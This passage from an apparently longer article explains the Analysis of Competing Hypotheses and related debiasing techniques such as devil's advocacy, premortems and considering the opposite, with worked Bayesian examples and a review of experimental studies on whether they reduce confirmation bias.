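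Some of the other techniques are much older than the CIA. In *Smart, Savvy, Insightful*, Nowick (2012) dates devil's advocacy to 1587, when the Vatican appointed an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood. For years, intelligence analysts could choose whether to use such methods. Then US agencies failed to warn of India's nuclear tests in 1998, failed to avert the attacks of 11 September 2001, and misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. Nowick, who led a team at the Department of Homeland Security that used these techniques, writes that the investigations into those failures pushed agencies to adopt the techniques.

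The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis, "as appropriate". It also requires someone to review finished reports for sound method. Neither provision mentions structured analytic techniques or ACH by name, although histories often credit the Act with making the techniques compulsory.

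The instructions are in the CIA manual *A Tradecraft Primer*, which the agency issued in 2005 and again in 2009. Its techniques fall into three groups: some expose assumptions and reasoning, some challenge the current view, and some help analysts imagine other outcomes. In the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that US intelligence agencies had greatly increased their use of the techniques since the Iraq failure. But when the researchers interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured whether the techniques improved its analysis.

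### The eight steps of ACH

Suppose a manager's new product sells far better than forecast in its first month, and she wants to know why before she orders a larger production run. She believes people simply want the product.

She first lists the possible explanations, ideally with colleagues who see things differently. They think of two more, a launch discount and a rival product being out of stock. Heuer warns against dropping an explanation just because nothing supports it yet. Someone who hides a plan well leaves few signs of it, so a lack of signs is very weak evidence that there is no plan.

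In the second step, the manager lists the evidence and arguments, including her own assumptions. For each explanation, she asks what she would expect to see if it were true, and whether any of that is missing. For instance, an army has to prepare its forces before it attacks, and she may learn more from the preparations it has not made than from those it has.

In the third step, she puts the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation.

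| Evidence | People want the product | The discount drew them in | A rival was out of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders were 30% above forecast | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The sales team says customers love it | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Orders halved in the week the discount ended | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Shops without the discount sold no more than forecast | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
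| The rival product never left the shelves | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Number of inconsistencies | 2 | 0 | 3 |

She fills in the table one row at a time, because working down the first column would return her to asking only whether the evidence fits her favourite explanation. The evidence in the first two rows, which probably impressed her most, fits all three explanations. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. In his example of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993, he gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statements, because Saddam might have said the same thing either way. The sales team, too, might be enthusiastic whichever explanation is true.

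In the fourth step, the manager rewords or adds explanations if she needs to, and moves the rows that don't help her choose between explanations to a separate list, which she keeps as a record. In the fifth step, she reads down the columns and tries to reject explanations. According to Heuer, the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies, here the discount, is probably the most likely. He gives much less weight to the number of consistent entries, because it is easy to compile a long list of evidence that fits almost any reasonable explanation.

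The sixth step is to check how far the conclusion depends on a few items. In the manager's table, only two rows count against real demand and not against the discount. If the shops without the discount had run out of stock, she can't use their sales to judge demand. If the discount ended in a holiday week, the fall in orders may be weak evidence too. Without those two rows, neither explanation would have any inconsistencies and they would tie, so she should check both rows before she does anything else.

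In the seventh step, she reports how likely all the explanations are, including the ones she thinks are wrong. Heuer points out that "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%, which leaves a large chance of error that the reader needs to know about. Finally, she writes down what future events would change her mind. If full-price orders climb back to their launch level next month, that would count against the discount explanation, and it will be harder to explain away if she has named it in advance. Srivatsan would require much the same of commanders.

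### Six other techniques

ACH is slow and suits questions with several possible answers and plenty of evidence. Most of the other techniques are quicker and address one type of error each.

A key assumptions check is meant to find beliefs that an analyst relies on without noticing. The analyst writes down the current conclusion, lists everything that must be true for it to hold, and asks why each one must be true and what could make it false. One standard question is whether an assumption was true in the past but is less so now. In Srivatsan's account, someone needed to ask that about the outdated satellite image of the primary school.

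Devil's advocacy is for a group that has agreed too soon. One person builds the best possible case against the group's view, whether or not they believe it. They review evidence the group ignored and look for new evidence against the group's view. Their case is deliberately one-sided, so Nowick says users should clearly label it as devil's advocacy.

In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups each build the strongest case for one of two rival views and then debate them, sometimes in front of a jury of colleagues. The aim is to stop an organisation from hiding a disagreement behind a vague compromise. Sometimes the organisers make people argue against their own position. Nowick ran an exercise like this on a threat to the United States, and some participants said afterwards that they better appreciated the other view. But a two-sided debate can miss a third possibility. Nowick gives the example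 of a health official deciding whether to vaccinate the public against a biological attack. Before setting up the teams, the official should consider other options, such as vaccinating only emergency workers or holding the vaccine in reserve.

Red teaming originally meant playing the enemy. People who know an adversary's abilities, aims and habits work out what it would do, which guards against mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders will act as one's own would. In 1932, the US Navy simulated a surprise Japanese air attack on Pearl Harbor. The attack succeeded, but according to Nowick the navy did not act on the finding. The term now also covers any organised attempt to find faults in the thinking of one's own side. Britain's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses it in this wider sense and describes red teaming as a way to correct faulty judgments before decision makers become attached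 to them.

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem to reduce the overconfidence that sets in once a group has settled on a plan. The group imagines that the plan has failed disastrously. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons, so that nobody's ideas get lost in the discussion. The group then goes round the room collecting the reasons one at a time, and returns to the plan to see what it can fix. This takes no more than half an hour. It produces a list of weaknesses but doesn't estimate the chance of failure. People can think of 20 ways for a good plan to fail, so a long list is weak evidence that a plan is bad.

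Considering the opposite is a technique one person can use alone. Before accepting a conclusion, they ask why it might be wrong, or how they would have judged the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. This is meant to counter one-sided reading of evidence. A manager who has just accepted a favourable survey would ask whether he would have trusted it if customers had hated the product. If not, he should go back and look for flaws in the survey.

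### ACH compared with Bayes' rule

Counting inconsistencies can point to the less likely hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses, H1 and H2, start out equally likely and an analyst has four independent facts.

| Fact | Probability if H1 is true | Probability if H2 is true | Likelihood ratio, H1 to H2 | Entry in the ACH table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | Consistent with both |
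| The fourth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Inconsistent with H1 only |

H1 has one inconsistency and H2 has none, so an analyst who follows the count will choose H2. Under Bayes' rule, the odds start at 1 to 1, double three times and halve once, ending at 4 to 1 in favour of H1, a probability of 80%.

The analyst filled in the table correctly. The error arises because the table uses one word, "consistent", for probabilities of both 0.8 and 0.4, so it can't show that each of the first three facts is twice as likely under H1. The fourth step can make the error worse, because the analyst may delete all three facts as having no diagnostic value, although together they multiply the odds of H1 by 8.

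The count works better when a fact is almost impossible under one of the hypotheses. If the fourth fact had a probability of only 0.01 under H1, the odds of H1 to H2 would be 0.2 to 1. H1 would have a probability of about 17%, and the analyst would be right to choose H2. At 0.05, the two hypotheses would be equally likely. The last piece of evidence in the manager's table is such a fact. If the rival product never left the shelves, a shortage of it can hardly explain her orders, however well that explanation fits the other evidence.

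Heuer does offer a way round the problem. He says it may sometimes be useful to put a number in each cell, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. An analyst who did this could multiply the numbers in each column, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024 for H1 and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0256 for H2. The ratio is 4 to 1, the same as with Bayes' rule, but Heuer doesn't tell analysts to multiply, and most of them learn a version that uses marks or scores.

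Woolley and McConnell's Chief Skeptic would use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and require numbers. It could do the multiplication instantly, but someone would still have to supply the probabilities, which are guesses in most real decisions.

### What critics object to

David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist who studies human judgment, thinks the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may rest on a misunderstanding of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that scientists can disprove a universal claim such as "all swans are white" with one counterexample, but can never prove it, however many white swans they find. Intelligence questions are seldom about universal claims. The claim that a particular country is building a nuclear weapon is about one case, and a single contrary report will rarely settle it, since the report may be wrong. Supporting evidence can also make such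 a claim much more likely, so an analyst who disregards it loses useful information.

In a later version of ACH, analysts rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative ratings. Suppose one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks higher, with a total of −1 against −2, although almost no evidence supports it.

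Heuer's own version is more cautious. He writes that intuitive judgment can't follow the scientific method completely, and he calls the count "only a rough ranking" because some evidence matters more than the rest. He then tells analysts to reconsider how each piece of evidence bears on the hypotheses and decide how much weight to give it. This answers part of the objection, but it leaves the hardest part of the job, weighing the evidence, to the same unaided judgment that ACH was supposed to improve.

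Mandel also objects that ACH does not define "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, and another that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence. A third may mark a fact as consistent because it resembles their mental picture of the hypothesis. Analysts who agree on every fact could therefore fill in the same table differently.

ACH also doesn't make analysts consider how common an event is to begin with. Suppose that in the four-fact example, H1 had started with a probability of 10% because events of that kind are rare. The four facts would raise its odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31%. H2 would then be more likely, but the ACH table would look the same. An analyst could add the low base rate as another row, since Heuer allows background assumptions as evidence, but it would get one mark like every other row,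 however rare the event.

Another weakness is that analysts judge each row separately, and none of the eight steps has them check whether two rows depend on each other. If the first three facts all came from one report, they might deserve the weight of only one fact. The odds would then be 2 multiplied by 0.5, or 1 to 1, favouring neither hypothesis. The philosopher Nicholaos Jones argues that analysts with the same evidence can get different rankings depending on how they divide it into separate items. If the manager recorded the fall in orders twice, once in units and once in revenue, she would add an inconsistency to two of her three explanations without learning anything new.

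Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues worry about overcorrection. Because everyone follows the same procedure, a technique that reduces overconfidence will help people who are overconfident and harm those who are not. Heuer reports that ACH commonly makes analysts less sure of what they thought they knew, and defends this by arguing that the uncertainty may be real. He may be right in many cases, but Mandel and Alan Barnes found that the intelligence analysts whose strategic forecasts they studied were, on the whole, not confident enough. More doubt would make forecasters like these even more underconfident.

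### What defenders reply

Defenders of the techniques value the count less than the record it leaves. Gustafson, in *Structured Intelligence Analysis for the Modern Military*, argues that the techniques force analysts to state their reasoning and examine other explanations. If two people disagree about the manager's conclusion, they can find the row in the table where they differ and argue about that, which is much harder to do with an essay that defends a single conclusion. But the record is less helpful when the marks are crude. A colleague who saw "consistent with both" beside the first three facts in the Bayes example couldn't tell that the analyst thought them twice as likely under H1.

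Another defence is that ACH makes people take more possibilities seriously. The National Academies describe the table as a way to direct an analyst's attention to all the data and all the hypotheses. Heuer believes it would have helped before India's nuclear tests in 1998, when US agencies had reported no sign that a test was coming. Analysts using ACH would have listed the possibility that India was hiding its preparations, and would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see any signs of them. This is plausible, but Heuer made the argument already knowing that the tests had taken place. Analysts would also have to consider concealment when a government is hiding nothing, and he doesn't say how many false alarms this would cause.

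Artner and colleagues examined a small sample of reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, and found that those using structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the rest. The techniques may not be the cause, since analysts may choose them for questions that already have many possible outcomes. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reports that used them were more accurate.

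Covering more possibilities takes time. A table with seven hypotheses and 20 pieces of evidence requires 140 judgments. Many of the analysts Artner and colleagues interviewed thought the techniques too slow for urgent work. Supporters reply that the effort saves time later in editing and in reaching agreement with colleagues. Artner and colleagues warn that the techniques are unlikely to help if analysts use them only to satisfy a requirement.

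Heuer's main defence is that he meant the table as an aid, not a formula. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," he writes. He says that analysts who disagree with the result have left out something that influences their thinking, and should go back and add it. In the Bayes example, this advice might help an analyst who sensed that H1 was more likely and went back to find out why. But it would also allow the manager, who started out sure that people wanted her product, to keep adding rows until the table supported her view. A reviewer who saw only the final version could not tell whether she had corrected an omission or defended her prior.

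## Does the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses reduce confirmation bias?

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) probably doesn't reduce confirmation bias in trained analysts, and there is little sign that it makes their conclusions more accurate. Its clearest success comes from a comparison of 12 people who had never worked as analysts. Later trials were larger and mostly found no benefit. But in several, the participants showed little bias to begin with, and most of the trials were too small to rule out a modest improvement.

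### The first two experiments

In a 2000 paper, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, described giving two problems to analysts at military intelligence centres. Some used a simplified ACH table and the rest relied on intuition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) says the structured method had a significant advantage, but according to Artner and colleagues, it markedly improved accuracy on only one of the two problems. Two problems are too few to show whether ACH suits some questions better than others or whether the good result was luck.

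*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether ACH stops people from favouring what they already believe, whereas Folker measured whether analysts got the right answer. The 24 volunteers worked for a large research corporation, and half had been intelligence analysts. They all investigated the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa and considered three explanations: the crew had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device.

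The volunteers received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The early rounds favoured over-ramming and sabotage, and the later ones counted against both, leaving friction with the least evidence against it. After each round, everyone divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely they thought each one was. Half the volunteers studied an ACH tutorial and scored each piece of evidence in a table as it arrived. The others just read the evidence and scored it all at the end.

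Cheikes and colleagues measured bias by checking whether people who were more confident in an explanation also rated the next round of evidence as more favourable to it. A correlation of 0 would mean confidence was unrelated to the ratings, and 1 would mean the two rose and fell together exactly. Across all 24 people, the correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a gap that chance could easily explain. The result changed when the researchers separated people by experience.

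| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experience as an analyst | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

The newcomers who worked without ACH were strongly biased, and those who used it were much less biased. The experienced analysts had little bias for ACH to remove. Those who used it were slightly more biased than those who didn't, but that difference could be chance. The calculation counts each person nine times, once for each of three explanations in each of three rounds, which makes the results look more certain than a comparison of seven people with five can be. The same team published an article with the same title in 2008 that also had 24 participants, so it should not count as a second success.

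ACH did not clearly help people abandon the explanation they first favoured. Both groups still gave over-ramming the most points at the end. The ACH group had raised friction by about nine points since the first round, while the other group had lowered it by about two, but individuals varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. Investigators never settled what caused the explosion, so the experiment could not show which group was closer to the truth.

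### A trial with 50 intelligence analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, used a problem with a right answer. They randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups. One group had half a day of ACH training and then had to follow ACH's eight steps. The other group could work however they liked and had the training afterwards. Most of the analysts were fairly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience.

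The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a prisoner belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the prisoner, such as his languages and clothing. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities, assuming the characteristics are independent within each tribe.

| Tribe | Share of the population | Correct probability for the prisoner |
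|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Finding the right answer requires both the facts and the population shares. Without the facts, the odds of Conda against Dengo are 30 to 45, or 0.67. With them, the odds are 46 to 31, or 1.48, so the facts together must be about 2.2 times as probable if the prisoner is a Conda. The facts hardly distinguish Conda from Acanda, since the odds are 6 to 1 beforehand and 5.75 to 1 afterwards. Conda is a much better answer than Acanda only because the tribe is larger. As the last section explained, ACH has no step that makes analysts consider how common each possibility is.

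Dhami and colleagues read the analysts' written work to see how they reached their conclusions. Some notes were too sparse to judge, so the totals vary.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
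| Relied only on supporting evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Relied only on contrary evidence | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

With ACH, more people considered which facts were diagnostic and checked their assumptions, but far fewer used the population shares. They chose the right tribe about as often as people who didn't use ACH, and neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

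The analysts also estimated the probability of each tribe. The prisoner belonged to exactly one, so the four estimates should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. When the same analysts judged only whether he came from one of the two hostile tribes or one of the two friendly ones, their totals were 95% and 98%. When people judge the parts of a possibility separately, the probabilities they give often add up to more than the probability they give the whole. ACH puts the hypotheses in separate columns and has no step for checking the total.

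The average estimate was wrong by 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Random numbers between 0% and 100% would have been wrong by 33 points. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, as could the difference between their totals. The results therefore don't establish that ACH made the analysts worse, but they also don't support the idea that it made them better.

### Was it a fair test of ACH?

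Dhami and colleagues asked the analysts without ACH to consider the relative likelihood of every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic facts and explain why they rejected the alternatives, which is much of what ACH is for. Twenty of these 25 analysts (80%) also reorganised the information, and 16 of those drew a table, nearly always with the hypotheses across the top as in ACH. The trial therefore compared the full technique with a few sentences of sensible advice. An agency needs that comparison when deciding whether to pay for training, but the result can't show whether ACH is better than no guidance.

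The problem also left out the situations in which ACH seems most likely to help. The four tribes were invented, so participants had no prior belief to protect. The instructions named all the hypotheses, so nobody could gain by thinking of one that others had missed. Dhami and colleagues reply that real intelligence problems are harder, with unreliable sources and missing information, and that they see no reason why a technique that fails on a simple problem should succeed on a harder one. This is reasonable for the arithmetic, but the study couldn't test whether ACH stops people from overlooking explanations, because participants were given them all.

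Defenders could also say that the analysts didn't really use ACH. Only five of the 25 followed its central rule of judging hypotheses by the contrary evidence alone. Another 19 also counted the supporting evidence, which was probably an improvement on the rule. A more serious problem was that only one of the 25 applied the scoring scale in the same way to every fact, compared with four of the nine analysts without ACH whose scoring the researchers could check. This may be partly because ACH doesn't define "consistent", as Mandel objects.

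Compliance has also been poor elsewhere. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which US Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH despite training and repeated instructions. Britain's Defence Intelligence has also changed the method, instructing analysts in its manual to score how probable each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up the scores.

That version fixes the error caused by counting inconsistencies, but it adds probabilities that should be multiplied. In the last section's four-fact example, adding gives the first hypothesis 2.6 (three times 0.8, plus 0.2) and the second 1.6 (four times 0.4). This correctly favours the first, whereas counting inconsistencies did not. But if the fourth fact had a probability of only 0.01 under the first hypothesis, adding would still favour that hypothesis by 2.41 to 1.6, although its chance of being true would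 be about 17%. Multiplying avoids this error because it lets one very small probability outweigh several large ones.

### Knowing which evidence matters

ACH did produce one large improvement, in how well the analysts judged which facts were useful. After the exercise, they rated how useful each of the 12 facts was for identifying the tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each fact could improve a guess. The average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Going through the table one fact at a time, and asking how well it fits each tribe, seems to have taught the analysts which facts were worth attention.

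But this knowledge did not improve their answers. Analysts who worked without ACH tended to give more accurate probabilities when they were better at judging the usefulness of the facts, but the two were almost unrelated among those who used ACH. One possible reason is that the technique gives good guidance on inspecting evidence but poor guidance on combining it. An analyst may see that one fact is far more informative than another, then give both the same mark of −1 because the scale is too coarse to show the difference. The researchers had not predicted this result, so another trial would need to confirm it.

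If the explanation is right, an advisor that only points out the most diagnostic facts may not help people with the harder task, which is judging how much those facts should change their confidence. In McKenzie's hula-hoop problem, too, people noticed that one answer was stronger evidence than the other but didn't change their confidence enough.

### Correcting and averaging the estimates

Correcting the analysts' estimates with simple arithmetic did more for accuracy than using ACH. Suppose an analyst gives four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. These add up to 120%, so at least one must be wrong. The closest set of figures that adds up to 100% is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, which takes five points from each. When the researchers corrected every analyst's estimates this way, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Dividing each figure by the total, an even simpler correction,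 reduced it to 13. The gap between the analysts who had used ACH and those who hadn't almost disappeared.

Averaging the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% less than at the start. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining just three analysts' estimates. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts did not help here, although it had in earlier research.

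These gains are less impressive than they sound. Someone who gave every tribe 25% would have been wrong by an average of 13.5 points, about as good as the typical analyst after correction. Someone who ignored the 12 facts and repeated the population shares would have been wrong by 9.5 points, almost matching the average of all 50 analysts. Much of the improvement came from removing impossible totals and smoothing out extreme answers. The researchers found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount.

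However, as the researchers averaged the judgments of more analysts, the group's ranking of the tribes came closer to the correct order. This didn't happen with random numbers, so individual analysts had evidently learned something from the facts, but their separate mistakes had hidden it.

Correction and averaging don't depend on what an analyst wanted to find, so they can't push everyone toward doubt as a devil's advocate might. They also can't supply an explanation that every analyst missed. If all 50 analysts had overlooked the right tribe, their corrected average would have been more orderly but still wrong.

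### When the evidence is uncertain

The British problem used exact percentages, which analysts seldom have. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH with vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check, in which one possibility was described as "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants with different reliability ratings.

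The cases had no right answers, so Karvetski and Mandel checked whether people's conclusions followed from their own beliefs. Before seeing the cases, participants gave the probability they attached to each phrase and rating. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75% and expects a poor informant to be right 55% of the time and an excellent one 95% of the time. The background check and the poor informant both point to a street artist, which makes the odds of a street artist 3 × (0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 3.67 to 1. The excellent informant says the suspect is a gang member, which divides those odds by 19, so by this person's own figures there is an 84% chance that the suspect is a gang member.

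People who used ACH came no closer than people who worked without it to the answers that Bayes' rule gave from their own probability estimates. Both groups were much too cautious by this standard. After correction for faulty totals, their answers were on average 13 points from 50%, while their own estimates implied 33 points. Some of that caution may have been sensible, because nearly a third of participants had assigned a probability of 0% or 100% to at least one phrase or rating. Someone who says that a "completely reliable" informant is right 100% of the time may not mean it when the informant accuses a particular suspect.

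The six cases included three pairs with the same evidence pointing in opposite directions, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. Answers departed from this pattern by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. An accusation from an informant who is as likely to be wrong as right should not affect the score, but it moved their scores about a third as much as a report that was certain to be correct. They seem to have responded partly to what the report claimed, whether or not they had reason to believe it.

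Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people estimated probabilities before and after using ACH. The estimates were less coherent afterwards, and the group's average estimate was less accurate. ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. This supports the objection that ACH has no step for checking whether one row of the table repeats another.

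None of these experiments gave people a view of their own to defend, so their results concern the quality of probability judgments more than confirmation bias. Whitesmith tested the bias more directly in 2019, using the version of ACH taught in Britain. According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence.

### Suspects and expert witnesses

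Legal cases offer a more natural test, because investigators usually have a suspect in mind. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect. The students could ask six of 24 questions, 12 about evidence of guilt and 12 about evidence of innocence. Beforehand, some learned about ACH and the others received general information about bias.

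Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and both rated the evidence of innocence as more important. This is the opposite of the bias the researchers expected ACH to correct. Perhaps the law students had already learned to presume innocence, or the general information about bias was enough to make the non-ACH group wary of bias. Many in the ACH group also failed to apply the method properly, and only about a third said they had used the table. The result is little evidence of how ACH would affect a detective convinced of a suspect's guilt.

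A 2025 experiment by Jana Otzipka had the same problem. According to Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, an entry in a library of reasoning methods, 222 law students assessed an ambiguous killing and showed no confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. But those who used ACH became more confident in their assessments of guilt, whereas Heuer had reported that it makes analysts less sure. If completing a table makes people more confident without giving them better grounds for it, the technique amplifies their belief. But the case had no known answer, so the experiment can't show how confident the students should have been.

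Unlike the earlier studies, Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a bias that ACH might reduce. They asked 159 people who knew how German courts assess the credibility of witnesses to act as experts in a child sexual abuse case. Each participant was told that the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution had hired them. (In Germany, the accessory prosecution represents the alleged victim alongside the state prosecutor.) Half used ACH, and half followed the usual German procedure.

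The participants' overall ratings of credibility did not differ noticeably according to who had hired them, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the allegation than those working for the accessory prosecution did. ACH had no significant effect on either measure. This is some of the best evidence against ACH, since the researchers had registered their predictions in advance and the participants did favour one side's evidence.

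The comparison was demanding, though, because German experts already have to consider alternative hypotheses and try to reject them before they accept an allegation as credible. Otzipka and Volbert were therefore testing whether the ACH table adds anything to a procedure that shares its basic idea. They also ended up with fewer than the 206 participants they had planned to recruit, because many volunteers knew too little about credibility assessment. Their final sample had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a much smaller chance of detecting a slight one.

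### Do trained analysts show the bias at all?

Many intelligence analysts do consider both supporting and contrary evidence. In an experiment published in 2024, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets judged which of two hypotheses was more likely. The problems were designed so that different ways of weighing the evidence led to different answers. About 66% answered as though they had weighed both kinds of evidence, 19% as though they had used only supporting evidence, and 15% only contrary evidence. Most of the British analysts who worked without ACH had also used both kinds.

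The Dutch participants who weighed both sides were best at accounting for the credibility of the evidence. Almost all of them changed their answer when the researchers changed the credibility ratings in a way that should have reversed it. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, did so, but that group had just nine people, too few for a firm conclusion.

An older experiment is less reassuring. According to Cheikes and colleagues, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner in 1989 asked pairs of US Army intelligence analysts to predict which of three routes an enemy would take. The analysts then received three rounds of reports. Each round had three reports supporting each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral ones, so the evidence gave no reason to become more confident in one route over the other. The analysts' confidence still tended to rise. They usually recognised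 when a report contradicted their view, but they gave such reports less weight than supporting ones and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

The two results are compatible. The American analysts had committed to a prediction before the reports arrived, and they had to interpret the reports themselves. The Dutch analysts had no earlier opinion on their question, and they saw all the evidence at once in a table that already marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. They may have been good at adding up evidence that someone else had interpreted, but still prone to one-sided reading once they had formed a view. Someone who asks an advisor about a plan they already favour is more like the American analysts.

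The researchers who ran the Dutch experiment also tested whether the table's layout matters. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence in one of three formats: an ACH table with hypotheses in columns, a table with hypotheses in rows, or ordinary paragraphs. Most people who saw the hypotheses in rows avoided the answer that came from counting only supporting evidence, while most people in the other two groups chose it. The researchers suggest that reading across a row lets people finish with one hypothesis before starting the next, so they have less to remember. Changing the layout would be an easy improvement if the finding were confirmed, but the study used only one test problem, and the researchers could not tell whether the people who avoided the error had weighed both supporting and contrary evidence or had considered only the contrary evidence.

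### How much weight the failures deserve

Small trials can easily miss a useful effect. If ACH really raised the share of analysts who chose the right tribe from a third to a half, a trial with 25 people in each group would fail to detect the improvement more than three times out of four. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 270 analysts instead of 50. In the actual trial, the share who chose correctly was three percentage points higher with ACH, but given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a 24-point loss to a 29-point gain.

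The same trial gives more information about the size of the analysts' errors, because a probability estimate carries more information than a right or wrong answer. The 95% confidence interval for ACH's effect on the average error runs from a 2-point reduction to an 11-point increase. This is good evidence against a large benefit on that problem, and most of the interval lies on the side of harm. The margin of error is therefore needed to tell whether a result that isn't statistically significant is nearly uninformative, like the one for right or wrong answers, or quite informative, like this one.

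The experiments also measured different things as confirmation bias. Cheikes and colleagues measured whether people's beliefs affected how they read new evidence, Maegherman and colleagues measured which questions people asked, and Dhami and colleagues measured whether people ignored contrary facts. ACH could help with one of these and not the others. For instance, it makes people look at contrary evidence, but they still score each item using their own judgment, and Otzipka and Volbert note that confirmation bias can influence the scoring. In these trials, only the newcomers in the USS Iowa experiment clearly had a strong bias and clearly showed less of it with ACH. There were only 12 of them, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a larger group.

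Two researchers reviewed six of the experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful. They advise intelligence agencies not to make analysts learn or use it. One of the two had helped run several of the experiments, but Whitesmith, Maegherman and colleagues, and Otzipka and Volbert worked separately and also found no benefit. The evidence of harm is weaker, since many of the differences that favour working without ACH could be due to chance. But ACH takes a lot of analysts' time, so agencies that require it should be able to show that it helps.

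## Do devil's advocates, considering the opposite and premortems work better?

These simpler techniques have somewhat better evidence than the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), but most of it is about what people thought or listed, and little of it shows that they judged more accurately. Considering the opposite reduced bias in several small experiments. Devil's advocates seem to improve decisions compared with no challenge, though a colleague who sincerely disagrees helps more. Premortems make people less confident in a plan, which helps only if they were overconfident.

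### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair, across two experiments with 150 participants in total. In the first, people with firm views on the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. In the second experiment, people chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality. Changing the materials to make the opposite possibility more obvious also reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. People who already think they are being fair may not know what else to do when told to be fair, whereas considering the opposite gives them a specific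 task.

The technique also reduces anchoring, the tendency of a number someone has just considered to pull their own estimate toward it. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. People who saw 65 then estimated 45% on average, and people who saw 10 estimated 25%. Neither prizes for accuracy nor warnings about the effect remove it. One explanation is that people test whether the number could be right by searching their memory for facts that fit it rather than facts that don't, and those facts are still on their minds when they make their own estimate.

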